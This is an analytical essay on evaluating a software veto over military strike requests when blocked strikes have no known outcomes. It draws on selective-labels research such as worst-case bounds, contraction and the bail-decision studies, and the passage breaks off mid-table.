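A force that correctly labels every strike it carries out still has no labels for the strikes its veto blocked. In the militia example, with both regions combined, officers sent 1,000 strike requests. The veto blocked 200, the force carried out the other 800, and investigators found that 40 of those were wrong. Suppose the investigators made no mistakes and applied one standard throughout, and nobody overrode a block.

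### The limits that arithmetic sets

Let R be the number of rightful blocks. The log doesn't give R, but it must lie between 0 and 200. The veto was right about the 760 sound strikes it allowed and the R wrong strikes it blocked, so its overall accuracy is (760 + R)/1,000. There were 40 + R wrong strikes in all, so the share it caught is R/(40 + R). Setting R to 0 and then to 200 gives the limits:

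| | No block was rightful (R = 0) | Every block was rightful (R = 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 76% | 96% |
| Share of wrong strikes caught | 0% | 83% |
| Share of sound strikes blocked | 21% | 0% |
| Base rate of wrong strikes | 4% | 24% |
| Share of blocks that were right | 0% | 100% |

Economists call such limits worst-case bounds, and the economist Charles Manski began their formal study in 1989. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, derives them by splitting a population into cases with known and unknown outcomes. For the base rate, the split is:

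base rate = (share wrong among strikes carried out × share carried out) + (share wrong among blocked requests × share blocked)

The log gives every figure needed to calculate the base rate except the share of blocked requests that were wrong, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The base rate is therefore at least 5% × 80% = 4%, if no blocked requests were wrong, and at most 4% + 20% = 24%, if all of them were. The gap of 20 percentage points is the share of requests whose outcomes are missing.

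More data of the same kind would not close that gap. If the veto handled 10,000 requests and still blocked a fifth of them, the range of possible base rates would remain 20 points wide. A longer log reduces only sampling error, which is already the smaller problem. With 800 labelled strikes, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run share of allowed strikes that are wrong runs from about 3.5% to 6.5%. With 8,000, it would run from about 4.5% to 5.5%.

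An overseer can still use the log to refute some claims. If a supplier said that its veto catches 95% of wrong strikes, a veto with 40 missed blocks would need 760 rightful blocks to reach that figure, and this one made only 200 blocks in total. The highest possible catch rate is lower still if investigators overlook wrong strikes. If they recognise only one in four, the true number of missed blocks is 160, and the veto caught at most 200 of 360 wrong strikes, or 56%.

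Scoring the veto only on labelled strikes does not solve the problem. Its accuracy on those is 95%, because 760 of the 800 strikes it allowed were sound. But it caught none of the 40 wrong ones, because a strike gets a label only if the veto allows it. Medicine has the same problem when only some patients receive the definitive test for a disease. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the study of this "verification bias" to 1983.

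Judging a veto by its best case would favor vetoes that block more. Suppose another veto blocks 400 of 1,000 requests, and 30 of the 600 strikes it allows are wrong. If all 400 blocks were right, its accuracy is 97% and it blocked 93% of the wrong strikes. Both figures are higher than the previous veto's best case, but the accuracy falls to 57% if all 400 blocks were wrong.

### Two vetoes behind one log

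Veto A is the excellent veto of the militia example. Veto B is less accurate but would have produced the same log:

| | Veto A | Veto B |
|---|---|---|
| Rightful blocks | 200 | 110 |
| Wrongful blocks | 0 | 90 |
| Missed blocks | 40 | 40 |
| Overall accuracy | 96% | 87% |
| Share of wrong strikes caught | 83% | 73% |
| Wrong strikes among the 1,000 requests | 240 | 150 |

The last row shows that any judgement about the veto implies an error rate for the officers. Anyone who believes the veto was Veto A must also believe that officers approved 240 wrong strikes in every 1,000. If a commander thinks officers get fewer than one in ten wrong, then he must also think that R is below 60 and that the veto blocked more than 140 sound strikes. An independent estimate of the base rate would let us calculate R, which is the total number of wrong requests minus the 40 that went ahead.

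The log can't even show whether the veto is better than no veto. Without the veto, all 1,000 strikes would have gone ahead, and 960 − R of them would have been sound. The veto makes more correct decisions only if R is above 100. Veto B is only slightly better than no veto, with 87% of decisions correct against 85%. Over the full range of R, the veto's effect could be anywhere from lowering accuracy by 20 percentage points to raising it by 20.

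Counting both kinds of error equally is a choice. If a force considers a wrong strike nine times as bad as the loss of a sound one, the veto is worth having once R exceeds 20. When the evidence can't settle which option is better, Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, favours choosing the one whose worst possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. At worst, keeping the veto would block 200 sound strikes, while removing it would let through 200 wrong ones, which at nine to one is as bad as losing 1,800 sound ones. The rule therefore favours keeping the veto, but this conclusion comes from the nine-to-one weighting, since the log supplies only the number of blocks.

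The two errors also tend to harm different people. D'Amour (2025) makes this point about lending in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*. When a lender approves a loan that goes bad, the loss is visible and falls mainly on the lender. When it refuses someone who would have repaid, the applicant is harmed and nobody observes the mistake. With a strike veto, a missed block may lead to the deaths of civilians near the target, while a wrongful block may lead to the deaths of troops or civilians whom the strike would have protected.

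Sometimes the records can't rank two systems. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives a simple case in which outcomes are known for a quarter of the population, half of them 0 and half of them 1. One predictor always answers 0 and another always answers 1. If every hidden outcome is 0, the first predictor is right 87.5% of the time and the second 12.5%. If every hidden outcome is 1, the scores swap, even though the records are identical.

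Comparing two versions of the same veto is often easier. D'Amour points out that software can be rerun on old cases, whereas nobody can find out how a loan officer would have decided yesterday's application under different conditions. Suppose engineers run a new version on the 1,000 requests. It would block 50 of the strikes that went ahead, of which 20 were wrong and 30 sound, so it makes ten more mistakes on these than the old version. It would also allow 60 of the 200 requests that the old version blocked, which could add anywhere from 60 correct decisions, if all 60 strikes were sound, to 60 mistakes, if all were wrong. The new version's accuracy is therefore between 7 points lower and 5 points higher. The 140 requests that both versions block don't affect the comparison, so the uncertainty comes only from the 60, which D'Amour calls the ambiguous set. According to *Does AI help humans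 make better decisions?* (2024), a randomised trial can also yield bounds of this kind.

### Filling in the blanks from similar strikes

Analysts who want a single number usually turn to imputation, which means predicting each missing label from similar cases that have one. Suppose the log records whether a target was in a town or in open country:

| | Carried out | Found wrong | Blocked | Imputed rightful blocks |
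|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towns | 240 | 24 (10%) | 160 | 16 |
| Open country | 560 | 16 (3%) | 40 | 1 |
| Total | 800 | 40 (5%) | 200 | 17 |

This method counts only about 9% of the blocks as right. If the veto was actually Veto B, the method misses 93 of the 110 rightful blocks.

That could easily happen if the veto used information that the log omits. Suppose it received live video that nobody stored, and blocked strikes in towns when people were walking near the target. The strikes it allowed in towns would then be those where the street was empty, but their recorded details would match those of the blocked requests. Imputation assumes that such unrecorded differences have no bearing on whether a strike is wrong. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random", and Manski argues that it is rarely credible outside an ideal experiment. With this assumption, a veto that made excellent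 use of the video would get the same score as one that chose which town requests to block by lottery.

The force could fix this by logging everything the veto receives. That is feasible for software but not for a judge, who may act on what D'Amour calls "intangibles" that nobody writes down. But a complete log creates a different problem, because a program without randomness always gives the same answer to the same inputs, so no blocked request has an exact match among the allowed ones. Arkin's ethical governor, for example, suppressed every attack on a target close to a cultural landmark, such as a cemetery. Its log would contain no strikes near cemeteries from which to estimate how many of those blocks were right.

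Imputation therefore requires that the log hold everything relevant that influenced the decision, and that every kind of request had some chance of getting through. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on both conditions to reach a single estimate, and offers only a range when the decision-maker may have seen information that is not in the data. If a veto has no randomness, a complete log rules out the second condition, because requests with the same logged details always get the same decision. The second condition can then hold only if the log is incomplete, which puts the first in doubt.

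A veto that blocks requests above a cut-off on a risk score is a partial exception. If the cut-off is 0.50, a blocked request that scored 0.51 can be compared with allowed strikes that scored 0.49. Manski accepts that such comparisons may be credible near a threshold, but not far from it. They could help judge a dozen borderline blocks but would reveal little about the requests that scored 0.90.

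De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose another way to handle cases that nobody ever allows. In New Hampshire, for instance, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so the data may contain no released murder defendants to learn from. Where experts almost always decide the same way, they treat the experts' decision as the correct label. They tested this on data from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using only the first referral for each of 47,305 children, and on a version of the data with partly simulated outcomes. In the simulated version, a model trained only on observed outcomes predicted badly for cases that call workers had confidently and correctly screened out, and tests on the observed cases alone did not reveal this failure.

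Treating consistent decisions as correct would be circular for a machine veto. Agreement among many experienced people is some evidence that they are right, although De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that it can also come from shared bias. A program that blocks every request near a cemetery is only applying the same rule each time. Counting those blocks as rightful because they are consistent would assume what the evaluation is supposed to test.

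### Putting a limit on the hidden difference

Critics often complain that worst-case bounds are too wide to use. Manski recounts that the statistician William Cochran and two colleagues suggested a similarly cautious treatment of survey non-response in 1954, and that Cochran later played it down for this reason. Manski replies that stronger assumptions give narrower but less credible conclusions, a trade-off he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

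Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, work between the two extremes. They let hidden cases differ from observed ones with the same recorded features, but only up to a stated multiple. A multiple of 1 gives ordinary imputation, and removing the limit gives the worst-case bounds. The table applies the idea to the whole log, without separating towns from open country:

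| How often blocked requests are wrong, compared with allowed ones | Rightful blocks | Share of wrong strikes caught | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 10 | 20% | 77% |
| 1 to 2 times as often | 10 to 20 | 20% to 33% | 77% to 78% |
| 5 to 15 times as often | 50 to 150 | 56% to 79% | 81% to 91% |
| No limit | 0 to 200 | 0% to 83% | 76% to 96% |

Rambachan and colleagues applied their method to 372,346 personal-loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, about a third of which led to a loan. They examined whether a credit score was less accurate for poorer applicants. If applicants without loans would have defaulted as often as similar applicants with loans, the score's mean squared error was 24% larger for people with below-median incomes. This gap persisted until they allowed applicants without loans to be 1.69 times as likely to default as similar applicants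 with loans. Beyond this "breakdown" level, the possible ranges of error for the two income groups overlapped.

Applying such limits from lending to a veto is risky. A twofold hidden difference is large for a bank, but a good veto should produce a much larger one, because its purpose is to separate wrong strikes from sound ones. Veto B's blocked requests were wrong 11 times as often as its allowed ones, and Veto A's were wrong 20 times as often. An analyst who took the range of 1 to 2 from a credit study would conclude that at most 20 of the 200 blocks were right, but only because that range excludes the larger differences a good veto would produce.

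The breakdown level is more useful here because it replaces a question that can't be settled from the log with one that people can debate. If both errors count equally, the veto is better than none only if blocked requests are wrong more than ten times as often as allowed ones. If a wrong strike is nine times as bad as blocking a sound one, it is enough for blocked requests to be wrong twice as often. An officer who has seen a few dozen of the blocked files might reasonably judge whether blocked requests were wrong twice as often as the rest, but could hardly say whether 87% or 91% of the veto's decisions were correct.

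If the force can recover some of the missing labels, it should choose carefully which ones. Mansouri's experiments hid known loan repayments and then recovered about 16% of the hidden labels. This removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty about large losses when Mansouri's method chose the labels, compared with 16% when they were chosen at random. The same could apply to strikes. Suppose 20 of the blocked strikes each endangered 50 civilians and the other 180 endangered one each. The veto may have kept anywhere from 0 to 1,180 civilians out of danger from wrong strikes. Labeling the 20 large cases would narrow that range by 85%, although the other 180 blocks would still have no label.

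### When the requests change

So far the 1,000 requests have been a fixed batch, but a force would want to know how the veto will perform next year, possibly in a different war. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, study how to predict performance in a new population when the old data have selective labels. If 70% of next year's strikes are in towns, up from 30%, and the error rates in towns and open country stay the same, about 8% of the strikes that go ahead will be wrong, up from 5%.

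To estimate performance over all cases, including unlabelled ones, Ulichney and Coston need four assumptions:

- The recorded features account for which cases have labels.
- Every kind of case has some chance of getting a label.
- Cases with the same features turn out the same way, on average, in the old and new populations.
- The new population contains no kind of case that was absent or extremely rare in the old one.

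They note that data cannot directly test the first or the third. In experiments based on records from American intensive-care units, methods that corrected only for the missing labels or only for the change of population could mislead. When an unrecorded factor affected both the outcome and whether a label was available, every method they tried, including their own, became increasingly biased. Their work extends imputation to new populations but does not solve the problem of the unstored video.

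The decisions may also change the population. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) study a lender that keeps retraining its model while applicants respond to it. They show that retraining only on accepted cases can make the model as wrong as its settings permit, even if applicants don't respond. In their example, every applicant would repay, but the model rejects one type that makes up 90% of them. Retraining on repayments from the other 10% pushes the model to the setting that gives the rejected type the lowest chance of repaying, whereas training on everybody would make it treat both types alike. Engineers who updated a veto using only the strikes it had allowed would run the same risk.

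Valdrighi and colleagues propose giving each rejected case a range of possible outcomes, based on the nearest accepted cases and a limit on how fast outcomes can change as cases become less alike. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) uses a similar smoothness assumption for actions that a past policy never took. Suppose a veto blocks everything within 100 metres of a hospital, and 10% of strikes at 150 metres are wrong. If that share can change by at most 10 points per 50 metres, then between 0% and 30% of strikes at 50 metres would be wrong. The width of this range depends heavily on the limit, which accepted cases alone can't reveal when the cut-off is fixed. Valdrighi and colleagues assumed they knew the limit in their main simulations, and in a further test they estimated it from a small group of applicants accepted at random.

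### Requests nobody sends

Officers may also change which requests they send in response to a veto. Suppose they learn during the first year that it blocks many requests in towns, so in the second year they don't send 150 requests that it would have blocked. The second year is otherwise like the first. The log then has 850 requests and 50 blocks, and again 800 strikes go ahead and 40 of them are found wrong.

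The veto looks better on paper only because 150 of the doubtful cases have left the log. It now blocks 6% of requests instead of 20%, and the limits on its accuracy have narrowed from 76–96% to 89–95%. The force has carried out the same strikes as before, and nobody has learned whether any of the blocks was right.

When officers choose not to send some requests, they add a second selection to the veto's own, and this one is harder to deal with. A blocked request has no outcome, but it leaves a file that an analyst can count and examine. Valdrighi and colleagues assume that the lender sees the file of every applicant, including those it rejects, and Manski's bounds require the share of cases with missing outcomes. Unsent requests leave no files and no count, so an analyst with only the log cannot calculate bounds that include them.

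Officers may stop proposing certain strikes for two opposite reasons. They may have learned to recognise wrong strikes, in which case the veto's greatest benefit never appears in its log. Or they may have given up on sound strikes because asking seemed pointless, in which case the veto does harm without blocking anything.

Some officers may reword their requests instead of dropping them. Valdrighi and colleagues mention loan applicants who change what the lender sees without becoming more likely to repay. Similarly, an officer could describe a compound at the edge of a town as isolated. Rewording is easier to detect than dropping a request, because the strikes go ahead and investigators can label them right or wrong. If 60 reworded requests got through and half of those strikes were wrong, the number of missed blocks would rise from 40 to 70.

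A force would need records from an earlier stage to count the requests that officers never send. In Hughes's account of AFATDS, a sensor reports a target before any officer approves a strike on it. Suppose sensors reported 600 targets in towns each year, and officers turned 400 of them into requests in the first year but only 250 in the second, which accounts for the missing 150. A new commander or a shortage of ammunition could also explain the drop, so the analyst would have to rule those out before attributing it to the veto. If the veto caused it, 200 possible strikes again have no known outcome (the 50 it blocked and the 150 that officers held back), so the range for accuracy over all 1,000 is again 20 points wide.

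## Learning from overrides, outages and differences between officers

Some strikes that a veto blocks, or would have blocked, go ahead anyway because an officer overrides the block, the software goes down for a night, or an update lets through requests that the old version would have stopped. These strikes get labels, so they can narrow the 20-point range that remains when an analyst has only the log. They can also mislead, because there is usually a reason they went ahead when similar strikes did not.

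### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a method called contraction, which compares a decision rule with human decision-makers without estimating any missing outcome. It requires several people who decide similar cases but differ in how often they approve them.

Suppose two officers each receive 1,000 proposed strikes, and a rota gives them similar ones. The lenient officer approves 900, and 90 of those strikes turn out to be wrong. The strict officer approves 800, and 64 turn out to be wrong. The force wants to know whether the lenient officer with a veto would do better than the strict officer without one. Contraction answers this in four steps:

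1. Take the lenient officer's cases. The 900 approved strikes went ahead and have labels, and the 100 refused ones do not.
2. Rank the 900 by the veto's risk score.
3. Remove the riskiest 100. The strict officer refused 200 proposals and the lenient officer has already refused 100, so this makes the totals equal.
4. Count the wrong strikes among the 800 that remain. Suppose there are 45.

The lenient officer and the veto together would have let through 45 wrong strikes, against the strict officer's 64, while carrying out the same number of strikes. The calculation doesn't involve the 100 proposals that the lenient officer refused, because they stay refused, so it makes no difference if the officer refused them for reasons missing from the data. The calculation also shows that the veto would have rightly blocked 45 of the 100 strikes it removed.

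Contraction can't assess a rule that would approve more than 90% of proposals, because some of those strikes would have no labels. It still suits a machine veto, which only removes strikes. Before a force installs a veto, every approved strike goes ahead, so the whole force can serve as the lenient officer. Engineers can run the finished veto on the stored requests, and every strike it blocks will have a label.

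That test is fair only if the files contain everything the veto would have received, including any live video, and engineers didn't train the veto on the same strikes. The result may stop applying once officers know about the veto and change what they send. After the veto is installed, contraction can still assess a stricter version of it, but can't show whether the existing blocks were right.

### The New York bail study

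In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) applied this reasoning to 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 73.6% of defendants before trial, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear in court. Under New York law, judges are supposed to consider only the risk of failure to appear at this stage. The researchers trained an algorithm on released defendants to predict that risk and tested it on cases not used in training.

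A defendant's judge depended largely on who was working that day. Within the same courthouse, month and day of the week, lenient and strict judges saw defendants with similar records on average, so the assignment was close to random. Kleinberg and colleagues divided the judges into fifths by leniency. The most lenient fifth released 82.9% of defendants, and the strictest fifth released 22.3 percentage points fewer.

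In New York, judges in the second most lenient fifth jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants than those in the most lenient fifth and had 9.9% fewer failures to appear. If the two groups had agreed about who was risky and differed only in how much risk they would accept, the stricter judges would have jailed everyone the more lenient judges would jail, plus the next riskiest defendants. They could have made all their additional jailings from the riskiest 12.0% of defendants, but only 33.2% came from that group. Jailing the same number in order of predicted risk would have reduced failures by 20.1%, and jailing only 2.8 points more than the most lenient fifth this way would have achieved the 9.9% reduction.

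A force choosing between a veto and stricter officers should therefore not assume that officers who refuse more strikes will refuse the worst ones.

Kleinberg and colleagues also simulated a larger change, in which the algorithm decides every case and so releases some people whom the judges jailed. This would reduce failures to appear by 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduce the number of people in jail by 42.0% with the same number of failures. Both estimates depend on imputed outcomes for the jailed defendants, so they also tested a worst case in which everyone whom the most lenient judges jailed would have failed to appear. The reduction in failures shrank to 58.3% of its original estimate, and the reduction in jailing shrank to 44.2% of its original estimate.

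The gains held up in this test because most of them came from jailing high-risk people whom the judges had released, and the outcomes for those people are known. A veto makes only this kind of change, since it can't approve a strike that officers refused.

Contraction assumes, among other things, that the most lenient judges were no better than stricter ones at spotting danger that the data don't record. If they were better, their judgment would explain part of the low failure rate, and adding the algorithm to a less perceptive judge's decisions would achieve less. To check, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model only on defendants whom the most lenient judges had released, then used it to predict failures among defendants whom stricter judges had released. If the lenient judges had been more perceptive, the predictions would have been too low, but they closely matched the actual rates.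 A force could run the same check on a lenient officer, who might, for instance, have had better video than colleagues.

The outcome in the data must also capture what decision-makers care about. A judge may worry more about violence than about missed court dates. In New York this made little difference, because an algorithm trained only on failures to appear would also have cut re-arrests for violent crime by 15% with the same number of people in jail. There is less reason to expect this with strikes, because labelling a block only as wrong or sound leaves out how much the target mattered. A veto could wrongly block few strikes and still lead to many deaths if those strikes were aimed at missile launchers.

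### From some overrides to all blocks

A force with a single veto has no more lenient one to compare it with. If officers can override the veto, though, those who do so often can play a similar part. In an invented example, Ames, Boyd and Cole take turns as the duty officer who decides whether to release blocked strikes, and the rota gives them similar requests:

| Officer | Released per 100 blocked | Of those, wrong | Share wrong | Possible number wrong among all 100 |
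|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | 10 | 2 | 20% | 2 to 92 |
| Boyd | 30 | 9 | 30% | 9 to 79 |
| Cole | 50 | 18 | 36% | 18 to 68 |

The ranges in the last column don't depend on any assumption about the strikes that stayed blocked. Cole released 18 wrong strikes, and the 50 that Cole left blocked could all be sound or all be wrong, so the total number of wrong strikes is between 18 and 68. Because the rota gives all three officers similar requests, that range applies to the others' blocked requests too. The ranges for Ames and Boyd contain Cole's, so they don't narrow it.

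To get a single number, an analyst has to extrapolate to an officer who releases everything. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, illustrate this with an imaginary "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly all defendants. If the court assigned cases to this judge at random, the failure rate among those released would be close to the rate for all defendants. No such judge exists, so they plot each real judge's failure rate against the share of defendants that judge releases, fit a line or curve, and read off its value at a 100% release rate.

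A straight line fitted to the three officers' shares in the table reaches 57% at full release, which would mean that about 57 of every 100 blocks were right. A quadratic curve through the same three points rises more slowly, turns down and ends at 34%. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that without a supremely lenient judge, the method is valid only if the chosen shape is accurate near full release. Some New York judges release 85% of defendants or more, so the extrapolation there covers at most 15 points, but Cole releases only 50%, so here it has to cover 50.

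The line and the curve imply different things about Cole's judgement. If the line is right, 39 of the 50 requests that Cole left blocked were wrong, so Cole was good at picking sound requests to release. If the curve is right, about 16 of those 50 were wrong. This is a lower share than among the strikes Cole released, so Cole would have done slightly better by choosing at random. We can't tell from the counts in the table which is right.

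Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, treat the assignment of cases to different people as an instrumental variable, something that changes which cases are released but has no other connection with the outcome. If the three officers handle equal numbers of requests, their formula amounts to dividing the extra wrong strikes by the extra releases. Cole releases 40 more strikes than Ames and has 16 more wrong ones, so the formula gives an error rate of 40% for the extra strikes.

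This answer is right for all blocked requests only if the hidden features that make a strike wrong are unrelated to how much its chance of release depends on who is on duty. Chen and colleagues call the assumptions behind an exact answer overly strong and derive bounds for when those assumptions fail. The example gives some reason to doubt the condition about hidden features. Going from Ames to Boyd adds 20 releases, of which 7 are wrong (35%), and going from Boyd to Cole adds another 20, of which 9 are wrong (45%). If the condition holds, the two percentages should differ only by chance.

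The range of 18 to 68 per 100 is wide but can still be useful. For the 200 blocks in the militia example, it means between 36 and 136 were rightful, while the log alone was consistent with any number from 0 to 200. If a wrong strike is nine times as bad as the loss of a sound one, the veto does more good than harm when more than 20 blocks are rightful. Even the low end is above that, so the overrides would settle the question in the veto's favour. If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 100, which falls inside the range, so the overrides would not settle it.

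These figures all treat the officers' counts as long-run rates. If each officer had handled only 100 blocked requests, the line's estimate of 57% would have a margin of error of about 45 points either way from chance alone. With 1,000 requests each, the margin would still be about 14 points. Comparing two regions or two kinds of target would require a separate extrapolation for each.

### Which blocks officers override

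Pooling the overrides would be simpler, but it would probably understate how often the veto was right. The three officers released 90 of every 300 blocked strikes, and 29 of those 90 were wrong, which would suggest that 32% of all blocks were right. But officers presumably override when they are confident that a strike is sound, so the released strikes are not a random sample of the blocked ones. If their confidence is justified, the share of wrong strikes is higher among those that stayed blocked. The two signatures and legal review in Arkin's design would increase this bias, since officers would probably attempt an override only in the clearest cases.

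Bail decisions offer direct evidence of which recommendations people override. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, where software recommends releasing or jailing each defendant. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to jail, or 18% overall. Releasing a defendant whom the software recommended jailing is the closest equivalent to overriding a veto.

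Among defendants whom the software recommended jailing, those the judges released anyway had fewer prior arrests and convictions than those they jailed, and were less likely to face violent charges. The observed outcomes therefore came from the milder cases. Even so, the defendants released against the software's advice were 14.8 percentage points more likely to miss court or be re-arrested than those released in line with it.

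A judge who overrides often may prefer to release more people, so a high override rate does not show poor judgement. To separate preference from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate. They estimated the algorithm's results by extrapolating to full release, as Arnold and colleagues did. By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% made overrides no better than random ones. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

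These findings depend on the extrapolation. Simple bounds that ignore the near-random assignment of judges put the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm anywhere from 0% to 98%. The extrapolation is more credible here than in the example of Ames, Boyd and Cole, because the judges released 83% of all defendants and several ways of extrapolating gave similar results.

The findings mean that an officer's confidence could bias the evidence about a veto in either direction. A skilled officer's overrides would contain too few wrong strikes to represent the requests that stayed blocked. An unskilled officer might release a fairly typical sample of the blocked requests, or even a worse one. An evaluator can't tell the two apart by how often they override, since skilled and unskilled judges in the bail study overrode the algorithm at similar rates. The judges differed in how they used information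 the algorithm lacked. The less skilled ones gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, for instance. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. Officers might react similarly to a recent attack and override blocks they would normally accept.

Override habits can also change quickly. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. If Cole overrides half of all blocks in a quiet month and a tenth after a scandal, averaging the two rates obscures a change that matters to the evaluation.

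Comparing officers also requires a rota that does not assign them to certain kinds of strike. In the bail study, a core group of judges covered the daytime shifts while nearby and senior judges covered nights and weekends, so Angelova and colleagues compared judges only within the same shifts and periods. A commander might similarly put the most experienced officer on duty for the hardest operations. Officers who want a strike approved might also hold a request until Cole is on duty. Cole and Ames would then receive different kinds of requests, and the comparison would fail even if the rota were random.

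Bail researchers mostly assume that a judge affects whether a defendant misbehaves before trial only by deciding whether to release that defendant. The equivalent assumption may fail for strikes, because an officer who overrides a veto may also delay the strike until the street is empty or choose a smaller bomb. Some strikes that would have been wrong as requested then turn out to be sound. Investigators might also look more closely at overrides than at ordinary strikes and so find more of the errors in them. An evaluator would have to compare the strike that took place with the original request, and examine every officer's strikes equally closely.

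### Updates, thresholds and outages

Changes in the software can reveal outcomes without anyone choosing individual strikes to release. Arnold and colleagues suggest that policy changes could serve the same purpose as differences between judges, if the timing of the changes is as good as random. Suppose the veto blocks every request with a risk score above 0.50, and the force raises the cut-off to 0.60. Strikes that score between the two now go ahead. If 40 of them go ahead in the next year and 14 prove wrong, about 35% of blocks in that band were right under the old setting.

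That number does not apply to requests that score 0.90, which remain blocked. But the force can now use contraction with the looser period in place of the lenient officer, to calculate how a cut-off of 0.50, 0.55 or anything else below 0.60 would have performed on the same requests.

A software update works in much the same way, except that the newly allowed strikes may be scattered across many kinds of target. If the force installs the new version from the earlier comparison, requests like the 60 it would allow will go ahead and get labels. Engineers can identify these requests by running the old version alongside the new one and recording which requests only the old version blocks. Requests that both versions block still have no outcomes.

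Forces rarely change software at random moments, though. A commander may raise the cut-off just before an offensive, when the targets are also about to change. Engineers may loosen the rules where they suspect the veto is blocking sound strikes. The strikes that an update releases would then include a smaller share of wrong ones than blocked requests in general.

Officers may also respond to an update of the veto by changing which strikes they request. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received an explicit recommendation in some cases and not in others. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation protects judges by reducing their liability for mistakes. Officers may likewise treat the veto's approval as protection and send more doubtful requests if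 an update lets more through. The share of wrong strikes would then rise even if the new version were no worse at recognising them.

Albright's study guarded against this kind of confusion. According to Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023), judges in Kentucky saw risk scores without recommendations until June 2011, when they began to receive recommendations only for cases below a sharp cut-off. Cases above the cut-off served as a comparison from the same period. A force could make a similar comparison by installing an update in one sector first, but it would have to choose the sector by lottery to be sure that nothing else set that sector apart.

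Of these events, only an outage can reveal the outcomes of all the requests a veto would have blocked. If the software goes down and the force keeps operating without it, every approved strike goes ahead. Engineers can later run the veto on the stored requests and count how many of its blocks would have been wrong, without extrapolating. But a system that defaults to inaction, as Oktenli proposed, would stop all strikes during an outage and produce no labels.

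Outages are also unlikely to happen at random. The enemy may have jammed the network, or the system may have failed under the load of a major battle. The same failure might cut off the video the veto normally receives, so that engineers can't reconstruct whether it would have blocked a strike. If officers know the veto is down, they may check requests more carefully, or hurry through strikes they think it would have blocked. The force can partly check for such effects by comparing the number and type of requests during outages with those in the days before and after.

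The number of strikes would be small in any case. If a force sends 1,000 requests a year and the veto blocks a fifth of them, about 27 requests would fall during ten days of outages, and the veto would have blocked about 5 of those. If 3 of these 5 strikes proved wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the share of rightful blocks would run from about 15% to 95%.

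## Testing the record for favouritism

Overrides and outages can sometimes show whether a veto is right often enough to keep. They are less useful for checking whether it treats different groups alike, because they produce few labels and the evaluator must split these between the groups.

A veto can favour one group over another by blocking sound strikes or allowing wrong ones more often for one group. Blocked strikes leave no outcome to observe, but investigators can at least partly detect wrong strikes that were allowed. An evaluator therefore needs to compare, between groups, both the share of sound requests that the veto blocks and the share of wrong requests that it allows.

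A group can be any set of requests with something in common, such as the unit or ally that sent them, the type of target or the region. Errors harm different people depending on the grouping. If the veto blocks one ally's sound requests, that ally's troops lose fire support. If it allows more wrong strikes in one region, more civilians there may die.

### Two tests of one log

Suppose the 1,000 requests came from two allied armies that share the same artillery:

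| | Army A | Army B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 500 | 500 |
| Blocked | 60 (12%) | 140 (28%) |
| Carried out | 440 | 360 |
| Found wrong afterwards | 22 (5%) | 18 (5%) |

The obvious test compares block rates. The veto blocked Army B's requests more than twice as often, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval: about 11 to 21 percentage points). But, as with the two militias, Army B may have sent worse requests, and comparing requests with similar recorded features can't rule that out if the log omits something important.

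The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test, which compares the results of decisions instead of their frequency. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) describes his example of lending. If minority borrowers repay their loans more often than white borrowers, the bank has probably been lending only to exceptionally qualified minority applicants. Similarly, if the veto software applied a stricter standard to Army B, the strikes it let Army B carry out should be wrong less often than Army A's. In this log, 5% of each army's completed strikes were wrong, so the test gives no sign of bias, although with so few wrong strikes the true rates could differ by about 3 percentage points either way.

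### What the averages hide

The outcome test can fail because it uses an average over all allowed strikes, while a double standard affects only the doubtful ones. Simoiu and colleagues illustrate this with police searches. Suppose white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers who search everyone above 10% treat both groups alike, but they find contraband in 75% of searches of white drivers and 50% of searches of black drivers. The outcome test would wrongly suggest that they search black drivers on weaker evidence. Economists call this infra-marginality, because the average includes cases far from the margin where the decision changes.

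The opposite failure is possible too. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) notes that two groups can have the same rate of successful searches even though officers search one of them on less evidence. The log of the two armies could conceal a difference of this kind. Here are two vetoes that would both produce it, with the risk that each request is wrong:

| | Army A | Army B |
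|---|---|---|
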